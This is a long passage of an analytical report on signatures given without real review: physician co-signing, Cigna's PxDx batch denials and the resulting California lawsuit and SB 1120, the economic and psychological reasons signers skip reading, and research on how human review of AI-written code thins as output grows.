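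A co-signature can cost the physician far more when a patient is injured. In 2016 a New York jury held an emergency physician 40% responsible for a $7 million judgment after he signed a physician assistant's note about a patient he had never seen. His share was $2.8 million. According to The Hospitalist, the assistant had diagnosed a muscle strain, but the patient had a dangerous build-up of pressure in the leg and suffered permanent nerve damage. In a 2006 Florida case, *Husak v. Siegal*, the court dropped the nurse practitioner from the suit. She had given the supervising doctor all the information he needed, and the judges thought he could have made the right diagnosis if he had looked at the chart, as his agreement with her required.

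### How often co-signers skip the reading

Nobody knows what share of co-signed charts physicians leave unread. Rachel Lindor, an emergency physician and lawyer at the Mayo Clinic, told the medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that it is "common" for physicians just to sign off on diagnoses without evaluating the patient themselves. This is her informed opinion rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show that the charts went unread, since a physician can read a chart carefully without seeing the patient.

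Lindor and her colleague Summer Ghaith examined 144 malpractice suits from 1985 to 2020 over care by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, 96 of which named the supervising physician. The supervising physician had seen the patient in five cases, had heard about the patient in 17, and had played no part in the visit in 71. The researchers couldn't tell in the other 51. These four groups probably cover all the suits, since they add up to 144, though Kusterbeck presents the five and the 17 as shares of the 96. Courts found the supervising physician negligent in about a quarter of the cases.

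Lawsuits are a poor guide to ordinary practice because patients seldom sue over care that went well. The study also counted contact with the patient and didn't measure time spent on the chart. Hospitals could learn more from their record systems, which generally log when a user opens a file. But as Reddy's trial showed, someone would first have to establish that the log records every way of opening the file. A chart can also sit open on a screen while the physician does something else.

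An unread chart is a nominal approval only if someone signs it as reviewed. Under Indiana's rule, physicians can lawfully leave 95% of the charts unread, provided that none of them signs those charts as reviewed. Melanie Heniff, an emergency physician and lawyer at Indiana University, suggests that physicians who must sign charts of patients they had no chance to see should write that they didn't see the patient. This keeps the signature accurate as long as they did review the chart, but it doesn't improve the patient's care.

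### Whether supervision makes patients safer

According to slides from Saint Louis University, no study had shown that physician supervision of advanced practice nurses increases safety. The slides drew on a state nurses' association that was campaigning against the restrictions. Even if the claim was right, a lack of such studies isn't evidence that supervision has no safety benefit.

Much of the research compares nurse practitioners with physicians. Mundinger, Kane and colleagues (2000), in *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*, randomly assigned patients in New York to one or the other. The nurse practitioners had the same authority as the physicians. After six months, the two groups were in similar health, based on the 1,316 patients who had kept their first appointment. This is good evidence about routine primary care, but six months is short,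 and a trial of that size could easily miss a difference in rare, serious errors.

In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied 44 Veterans Health Administration emergency departments where nurse practitioners could work without physician supervision. They used chance differences in who was on duty to separate the effect of the clinician from that of the patient's condition. Nurse practitioners kept patients about 11% longer than physicians did, and their patients had about 20% more preventable hospital stays in the following month. Performance varied more within each profession than between the two, so many nurse practitioners did better than many physicians. The results suggest that involving a physician might often improve care, but they don't show that having one read the charts afterwards would.

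Changes in state law come closer to testing supervision itself. By 2023, 27 states no longer required it for all or most nurse practitioners, though some still require it for the first months or years of practice. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and colleagues, 2016) found that looser rules lowered the price of a child's routine checkup, with no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2019) found that mental health improved where nurse practitioners gained the right to prescribe independently. The Hospitalist also cites a 2017 study in which looser laws reduced the number of malpractice payments by physicians in nurse practitioner cases by as much as 31%, but that may only be because fewer physicians were supervising and could be sued.

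Few of the errors a chart review might catch would show up in infant mortality or insurance premiums. A new law also changes more than supervision. If it lets nurse practitioners open clinics where there were no doctors, patients may gain more from being seen at all than they lose from going without chart review.

The studies of state laws also measure supervision as physicians actually practiced it. If many physicians supervised as Collip did, ending the requirement would remove very little review, and outcomes would barely change even if careful review were valuable. These studies are therefore better evidence against the legal requirement than against reading the charts. To test whether reading the charts helps, researchers would have to compare nurse practitioners whose physicians read the required sample, and act on what they find, with those whose physicians only sign.

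## Insurance denials picked by software and signed in batches

At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, software picked out bills that the company might refuse to pay, and its doctors signed the refusals in batches. In the earlier medical cases, people chose which documents a physician would sign. Cigna still needed its doctors' signatures because many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny a request for care as medically unnecessary.

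### From billing code to denial letter

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum traced it to Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna had brought in around 2010 to find savings. Normally, staff entered a claim, a nurse screened it and a doctor reviewed it. Processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna paid for them.

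Muney's team reduced the work of denying a claim by drawing up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept each one. A physician's bill has codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and the software compares the pair with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

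Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records and approved the denials in bulk with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The patient then got a letter, signed by the medical director, saying the service was not medically necessary.

Cigna applied medical judgment mainly when it wrote the list. The company says the policies behind the list rest on peer-reviewed research, and a good list could well be more consistent than dozens of hurried doctors. But a list can only use information recorded in the codes. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received for denial didn't even include the patient's race and gender.

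In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. A conventional denial would have cost more than the $135 it saved, so Cigna would probably have kept paying for most of the tests if its doctors had had to open every file.

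### How ProPublica got 1.2 seconds

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that the reporters reviewed. One spreadsheet listed the medical directors by name, and a column headed "PxDx" showed how many cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said those numbers were denials. Cigna sent its directors a scorecard like this every month. The company did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions about the figures.

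One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied about 60,000 claims in a single month and 121,000 in January and February together. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in two months. If the 300,000 denials date from the same period, these three people signed most of them.

At 1.2 seconds each, 121,000 denials take about 40 hours, or one working week out of the two months. David Becerril, the physician who signed brace orders for telemarketers, spent more than twenty times as long on each order. The 1.2 seconds is only an average, and a doctor who approves 50 denials with one click may not have looked at any of them individually.

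If the medical directors had regularly pulled claims the software had flagged out of the batch and paid them, that would be good evidence of review, however fast they worked. But the spreadsheet counted denials, and Cigna's public defense gives no figure for flagged claims its doctors decided to pay.

### Cigna's defense

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a public statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to pay physicians faster. The company said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, that it covered only for specific diagnoses. It also said that the software matched codes without using artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and that the check took place after treatment, so no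 patient went without care because of it.

Cigna adds in a longer fact sheet that PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims. Physicians can appeal a denial or resubmit the claim with an updated diagnosis code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied service. According to Cigna, savings go to employers and other clients, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. The company also says that other insurers and Medicare use similar processes.

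Cigna gave a fuller account of the doctors' part in its half of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a California lawsuit. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information", and could approve the denial if they agreed with it. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

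Much of this is compatible with what ProPublica reported. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, PxDx checked about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without delay. Prompt payment benefits physicians, but it doesn't show that anyone reviewed the 300,000 denials.

The claim about patients' costs is less convincing. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose own vitamin D test went through PxDx, received a $350 bill. Cigna acknowledged a "potential for increased out of pocket costs" in its 2014 presentation on the nerve test. When the network rule does protect the patient, the physician who performed the test goes unpaid.

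Cigna says Medicare automatically denies a claim when the diagnosis doesn't fit its coverage guidelines, but ProPublica says Medicare's automatic system only blocks wrongly coded claims and doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. Even if Cigna is right, Medicare's automatic denials are a poor precedent for an insurer whose doctors have to make the decision.

Cigna's best argument is that PxDx is a coding check. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill names a different one, a doctor can confirm the mismatch in seconds, and ten minutes with the file may not change the answer. But van Terheyden's letter described his test as not "medically necessary", which is a conclusion about a patient. Cigna (2025) has since admitted in its formal answer to the lawsuit that it used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Muney, who helped create the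 system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He considered manual review inefficient, partly because Cigna would have had to hire many more medical directors.

### One appeal, and the 95% who don't

Van Terheyden's doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his patient's bone pain, and a blood test in the fall of 2021 confirmed the deficiency. Dopke signed Cigna's letter refusing to pay for the test. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden pointed out that he couldn't have documented a deficiency without a test. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, who decided seven months after the test that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

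Looking at a patient's records doesn't guarantee a good decision. The second Cigna doctor cited the records, so he or his staff had presumably looked at them, but the outside reviewer still thought he got the case wrong.

Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would produce 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand whether or not they were correct. Even if Cigna lost every appeal, it would have reversed only 5% of its denials, so a low reversal rate couldn't show that the list was accurate. A high reversal rate among appeals wouldn't show that most denials were wrong either, because patients with good cases are probably more likely to appeal.

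Cigna told the court that its medical directors "can and would overturn" denials when they received evidence that a test was necessary, but it gave no numbers. Its fact sheet also doesn't include the number of physicians who resubmitted claims with a new code. An outside doctor could settle the question by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

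Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system, as a reporter described it, raised "some red flags". The state requires medical directors to be objective and flexible with each case, which the regulator thought would be difficult if they only rubber-stamped the software's output. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that other state insurance commissioners and members of Congress also voiced concern. These were all reactions to a news story rather than findings of an investigation.

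Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

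Drozd reached the same conclusion about California's rule that a clinician must make the decision. If doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, he reasoned, they couldn't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not decide whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate or whether Cigna had broken the law.

Cigna also argued that federal law on employee benefit plans overrode the state rule. The federal law exempts state insurance regulation, and Drozd held that the clinician rule qualified for this exemption because it limits the bargains that insurers and customers can make. Californians can't accept a lower premium in exchange for letting someone or something other than a licensed professional judge medical necessity. Muney defended a similar trade when he said manual review adds expense to medicine.

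Drozd dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that PxDx denials always came with a particular kind of letter and that the company had sent none for these three patients' claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that plaintiffs in such cases can struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claims.

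By August 24, 2026, only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had turned over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Subject to the judge's approval, the plaintiffs planned to ask on October 29 to represent a wider class of patients, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) tracks a similar suit under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers are coordinating their questioning of Cigna's witnesses. The testimony and documents should be a better source on how the doctors worked than either side's summary.

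### What SB 1120 requires of the doctor

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), signed in September, lets insurers use software in coverage review but bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, according to The Almanac's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* (2024).

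When Cigna's doctors were signing batches of denials, California already required a clinician to decide. The new text adds a description of what deciding involves and removes two possible defenses. Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm, but the law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", and Cigna itself calls PxDx software. An insurer might also read "requests for authorization" in the older rule as meaning only permission sought before treatment, but the new provisions expressly apply to reviews after treatment too.

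Batch signing as the former employees describe it would clearly break this law, because a doctor who sees no records can't consider a patient's circumstances. The process Cigna described in court would probably break it too, because a medical director who looks at two codes and a coverage policy has little information about the patient. Cigna could argue, though, that the diagnosis code covers the relevant circumstances and that the patient's history isn't "applicable" to a simple test.

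California's SB 1120 is hard to enforce against a doctor who opens each file for one second before signing the denial. The law doesn't set a minimum review time, limit how many denials a doctor may sign in a day, or require insurers to record which pages the doctor opened. A doctor who didn't consider the file would still violate the law, but a regulator would have to prove it. The state can inspect the software, fine an insurer for each failure and prosecute willful violations. Its inspectors would probably learn more from the insurer's signing logs than from the software.

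The law doesn't restrict automatic approvals, so an insurer can have software pay the easy claims and have its doctors review only possible denials. It can also still pay for cheap tests without review, as Cigna did for the nerve test before 2014.

*Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, a summary by the benefits consultancy NFP, mentions a number of pending bills in other states. One of them, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1856* (2026), would go further than California and prohibit AI in utilization review, the process by which insurers decide whether care is necessary. Whether the ban would cover PxDx depends on how it defines AI, since Cigna says its software only matches codes. A ban on AI alone also wouldn't stop doctors from signing denials in one second, because a clerk could sort the same claims by hand using a printed copy of Cigna's list.

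## Why signers approve without looking

Most of the signers in these cases would have paid for careful reading with their own time, while the benefit went to a homeowner, a patient or a court. A signer who thinks only of his or her own interest will check an item when

$$p \times d \times r \times F > c$$

Here p is the chance that the item is wrong, d is the chance that checking finds the error, r is the chance that somebody traces a missed error back to the signer, F is the penalty that follows, and c is the cost of the time spent checking. The left side is the expected penalty that a check avoids.

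### What a check is worth to the signer

In an invented example, 2% of items are wrong and a 15-minute check finds 80% of the errors, as in the office of ten reviewers. One missed error in a hundred comes back to the signer and costs $100,000, and the signer's time is worth $60 an hour. A check then avoids an expected penalty of $16 and costs $15, so it is barely worth doing.

It stops paying once the items become more accurate.

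| Share of items that are wrong | Expected penalty a check avoids | Reading time worth that much | Penalty at which a 15-minute check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16.00 | 16 minutes | $93,750 |
| 0.2% | $1.60 | 96 seconds | $937,500 |
| 0.02% | $0.16 | 10 seconds | $9,375,000 |

The people who rely on the document have more at stake than the signer. If each missed error costs them $10,000 and 0.2% of items are wrong, a check is worth $16 to them but only $1.60 to the signer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this gap by giving the worker and the institution separate losses from a failure.

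Signers can also choose how long to check, and they have less reason to check when other people bear most of the harm from errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) considers a machine's draft in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes of somebody's time. If the reviewer cares about all 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile only when more than 0.85% of such drafts are wrong. For a signer who bears a tenth of the harm, Lijo's formula gives a threshold of 10%, so the signer could rationally leave every draft unread even if one in twelve was wrong.

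Signers who are paid per signature can lose income by checking what they sign. If signing an item unread takes 30 seconds and earns $20, a signer could earn $600 in the 15 minutes it takes to check one item. They lose this income only if more items are waiting. A physician who receives three or four $20 orders a day gives up only some free time by reading them.

When the employer sets the pace, the signer may have no time to check. Signing 400 items in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, while checking each for 15 minutes would take 100 hours. The signer must then either sign without checking or refuse and risk losing the job. On the numbers above, each unread item adds $20 of expected penalty, or $8,000 a day, and anyone who calculated that would quit. But if only one missed error in 100,000 led to a penalty for the signer, the expected penalty would be $8 a day. GMAC's signing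 team was probably closer to the $8 case, because so few homeowners contested a foreclosure.

Past shortcuts also weaken the reason to avoid new ones, because a signer can lose a license only once. With the original numbers, each unread item has a one in 5,000 chance of exposing the signer. Someone who has already signed 10,000 unread items has an 86% chance of eventual exposure, so checking the next item avoids only about $2 of expected penalty, compared with $16 for a signer who has no unread items.

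### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Employers can pay for careful checking, but it costs more as the work gets more accurate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They consider a person employed to catch an AI system's rare, unpredictable failures. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that the pay required to keep that person vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because the person spends more and more effort on outputs that were already right.

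In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, the AI errs with probability p, and the employer can't see how hard the reviewer works. Pay depends only on whether the finished outputs are correct, and it can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. The reviewer knows the AI's error rate and weighs pay against effort. Extra effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs, sustaining any given level of effort requires an expected payment of at least a constant divided by p, so halving the error rate doubles that minimum.

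The $15 check shows why. Suppose the employer pays a bonus for every correct item. At an error rate of 2%, a check turns a wrong item into a right one only 1.6% of the time, so the bonus has to reach $937.50 to cover the cost of checking. A reviewer who reads nothing still collects it on the 98% of items that were already right, averaging $919 an item, compared with $934 for a reviewer who checks everything. The employer therefore spends $934 an item to get a $15 check, and at an error rate of 0.2% it would have to spend more than $9,000. More elaborate schemes, such as rewarding reviewers who agree with one another, might slow the increase, but Yin and colleagues prove that the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

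Fines would be much cheaper for the employer. A fine of $937.50 for each wrong item creates the same incentive as the bonus, and it would cost a careful reviewer only $3.75 an item on average. But the fine must also grow tenfold whenever errors become ten times rarer, and eventually it exceeds what the reviewer can pay.

Fines also lead people to hold back work. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models employees who submit AI-made work only when the expected bonus exceeds the expected fine. Wrong deliveries fell from 61.3 under a contract without fines to 2.9 under one with fines, but correct deliveries also fell, from 38.3 to 19.4.

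The paradox is weaker if reviewers care about getting the work right for its own sake, as many professionals do. Yin and colleagues' theorem assumes that reviewers respond only to pay and effort. It therefore can't establish the claim in Wharton's summary that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, though that claim may be true. The theorem also covers only pay based on accuracy. An employer that plants known errors and rewards reviewers for correcting them can sustain effort at a finite cost, however rarely the AI itself fails.

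Wharton lists what a rational firm might do instead of paying for vigilance. It might limit its use of AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. A firm that needs a signature by law can't openly rely on the AI alone, but it can get much the same result by paying someone to sign without paying for the time to review.

### Rare errors and trusted machines

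Even reviewers who look miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in simulated baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. Only three or four in every 1,000 North American women screened for breast cancer are likely to have it.

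At these rates, searchers would still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare, with 30 misses in 10,000 scans compared with 350 when targets are common. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer error-prone work, but it does undermine the assumption that a reviewer who catches 93% of common errors will catch 93% of rare ones.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Searchers who seldom find anything stop sooner and inspect less of the image. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group found that forcing people to respond more slowly didn't help them find rare targets. A minimum reading time might therefore help less than one would hope.

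Motivation and rewards reduce the effect, so it isn't a fixed limit of eyesight. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "absent" can fall into a habit of giving that answer too quickly, so some of the effect may not come from poor searching. Document review differs from a baggage scan because a reader may not know what kind of error to look for. The experiments make it plausible that signers miss rare errors in documents, but they don't justify applying the 30% figure to document review.

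A reviewer who sees a machine's answer first may also be drawn toward it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead a person to miss a problem the machine didn't flag or to follow a wrong recommendation. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced mammogram readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. That gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from right suggestions helping the readers.

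Other experiments found people trusting AI too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI alone beat about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't, because they gave its predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people also underweighted the AI's predictions, yet worked less hard when it was confident. A signer can therefore skip the reading without trusting the AI much.

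Signers' beliefs about the machine still affect how hard they look. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a model that a better AI improves joint performance if people judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, they may withdraw so much effort that a better AI makes the joint result worse over some range. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. Recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to Ethan Mollick's account of the results, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024).

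Reviewers may not notice when they are checking badly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that in user studies where people checked AI agents' work, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Some signers may sincerely believe they have reviewed a document when they have only looked at it quickly.

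Signers may also lose skill. *The Institutional Window* sets out a model in which people learn from the machine's failures and lose skill when they let it do the work. A more reliable machine gives them fewer failures to learn from, so they have to do a larger share of cases themselves to stay competent. In the model, that share is above 90% for radiologists. Losing skill would lower d, the chance that checking finds an error, just as lower error rates reduce p.

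### Signers who can't see enough or refuse

The rules usually require the signer to hold a license or a corporate title, which several people in a large company may have. The employer can then choose whoever is available and willing to sign quickly. This helps explain how bank employees came to sign affidavits without being able to define the word.

Employers also divide the work, so each person sees one part and assumes someone else has checked the rest, as happened at GMAC. Suppose three people handle a document and each would catch 80% of errors working alone. If their checks are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three, but if each relies on the others and catches just 20%, 51% get through.

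A signer who finds a problem needs some way to stop the document. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, where the rejection prevents it. Even when a document can't take effect without a signature, the signature may not be an effective gate. If a company has eight authorized signers and puts rejected documents back in the queue, another signer may sign what the first refused. A document that each signer has an even chance of refusing would still get a signature 99.6% of the time if it could go to all eight.

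Signers can approve hastily without any of these pressures. Utah's judges could refuse any warrant and had time to read more, yet their typical review took about three minutes.

### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human in an automated system who, as Naito summarizes it, absorbs responsibility without keeping meaningful control. The name comes from the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the passengers. Here, the person takes the blame, which protects the surrounding system.

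Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC fits half of the description. He didn't control the number of papers, the loan database or the lawyers' drafts. But the Maine court penalized GMAC over his affidavit, and the big servicers paid for the national settlement.

The physicians who sold signatures fit this pattern less well. They could have declined any order without losing a salaried job. The courts held them responsible for the orders they were paid to sign, but they were not the only ones blamed. The owner of the company that paid David Becerril received a much longer sentence than he did.

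A physician who has to co-sign notes after the patients have gone home comes closer. A New York emergency physician, for example, shared liability for a patient he had never seen, though he could presumably have questioned the note before signing it.

Whether it is fair to blame a paid signer depends on how much choice they had. Someone who understands the risk, can safely refuse and takes the fee has accepted it, while an employee who must sign to keep a job has much less choice. The difference also matters for deterrence. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, finds in a theoretical model that making an AI system's operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. A threat of punishment could have made a brace-order physician phone the patient. It couldn't have given Stephan the extra hours he needed, though it might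 have made him refuse the job.

### Were the signers simply dishonest?

Some signers were dishonest. Forging a colleague's signature takes intent, and so does continuing to sign after a relative complains of fraud. Psychology can't excuse the false sworn statements either. A tired reader can miss an error innocently, but signers who swear they examined records they never opened know that the statement is false, unless perhaps they don't understand the oath.

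The same people check less when their circumstances change, and dishonesty doesn't explain why. Patent examiners granted more applications after promotions cut the time they had for each one. David Young, the Texas physician, testified that he used to phone his patients, before the orders multiplied. People searching baggage scans had no reason to be dishonest, but they still missed a larger share of targets once targets became rare.

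Employers may also select for dishonesty. Suppose 5% of qualified people would sign documents unread. A company that allows one minute per document will lose most of the other 95%, but it can find five willing signers by approaching 100 candidates. The terms of the job will then leave it with signers who are less scrupulous than their profession as a whole. Punishing those five would remove them but leave the terms unchanged. At GMAC, bulk signing continued for at least three years after a Florida judge's 2006 finding of false testimony.

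## Human sign-off on AI-written code, notes and court filings

Software teams keep the approval records that most of the earlier cases lacked. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for a colleague's approval. The colleague can read the changed lines, comment on them, ask for revisions or approve. After approval, somebody merges the change into the main program. GitHub, which hosts much of this work, records which account approved which version and when.

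For most software, no law requires these approvals, and the reviewer has no license to lose. Companies require them because a second reader catches mistakes, and sometimes because customers want evidence that nobody can alter the product alone. The records show what happens to approval when AI multiplies the work, but the reviewers risk much less than a physician or licensed engineer.

### One company that doubled its output

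He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set each engineer the goal of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without usage limits. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

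The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's share of the rise, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. About 12% came when the developer started, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and two stricter methods gave smaller effects. Reviewers had to handle all the extra requests, including any that AI didn't cause.

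The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each reviewer's reading more than doubled.

| Review a pull request received | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Approximate change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times |
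| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% | 3 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

The last column multiplies the change in each share by the growth in requests. People reviewed more than twice as many requests as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

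A reviewer may read code carefully and approve it without comment because they found nothing wrong. But if reviewers had kept reading as carefully while the number of requests grew, they should have left more comments in total, unless the code had become much cleaner.

A shortage of time seems to explain the thinner review better than trust in AI does. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more human comments. Reviewers were reading less of everything, whether or not it was labeled as AI-written.

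The company first let a queue form. At its peak, the slowest tenth of requests took 66 hours or more from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merging. That figure later fell because fewer requests went through the queue, and late in the study the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. Requests that got a commented human review stayed slow, with the slowest tenth taking about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

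Despite this, the available signs of quality held steady. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who made AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same place within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were probably busier. This is the best evidence in the software studies that a company can reduce human review without obvious damage.

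He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It supports little beyond that, and it doesn't show that the lost review was worthless. A change is reversed only if someone notices the problem, and the company's records didn't cover outages, security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The merge rate is weaker evidence still, because more lenient review would also keep it high.

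### Much more code, slightly more software

Human work after the coding stage can also hold output back. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to coding agents, which can write and submit a whole change by themselves. Using all of them raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions published for use, by only 30%.

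Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the one before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code does little to replace missing human work. For one stage, with X for the incoming code, H for human effort, both starting at one and equal weights assumed for simplicity, output is

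$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If H stays at one, tripling the code raises output by 24%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

These human steps include reviewing code and deciding what to publish, and the study doesn't separate the two. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. An optimistic reading is that reviewers were still holding back code they hadn't checked.

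In MIT Sloan's account of the study, the benefit of AI tools depends on whether they ease the steps that follow coding. A company can ease review by helping reviewers work faster or by asking less of them, and the number of releases would rise either way.

### How people review agents' code

Code on public GitHub projects is often merged without human review, even when a person wrote it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's were merged with no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 332 active projects and found human review rates 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI-written changes, with a median gap of 8. When the researchers weighted the data by contributor, the gap had no consistent direction, so a few prolific people may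 account for much of it.

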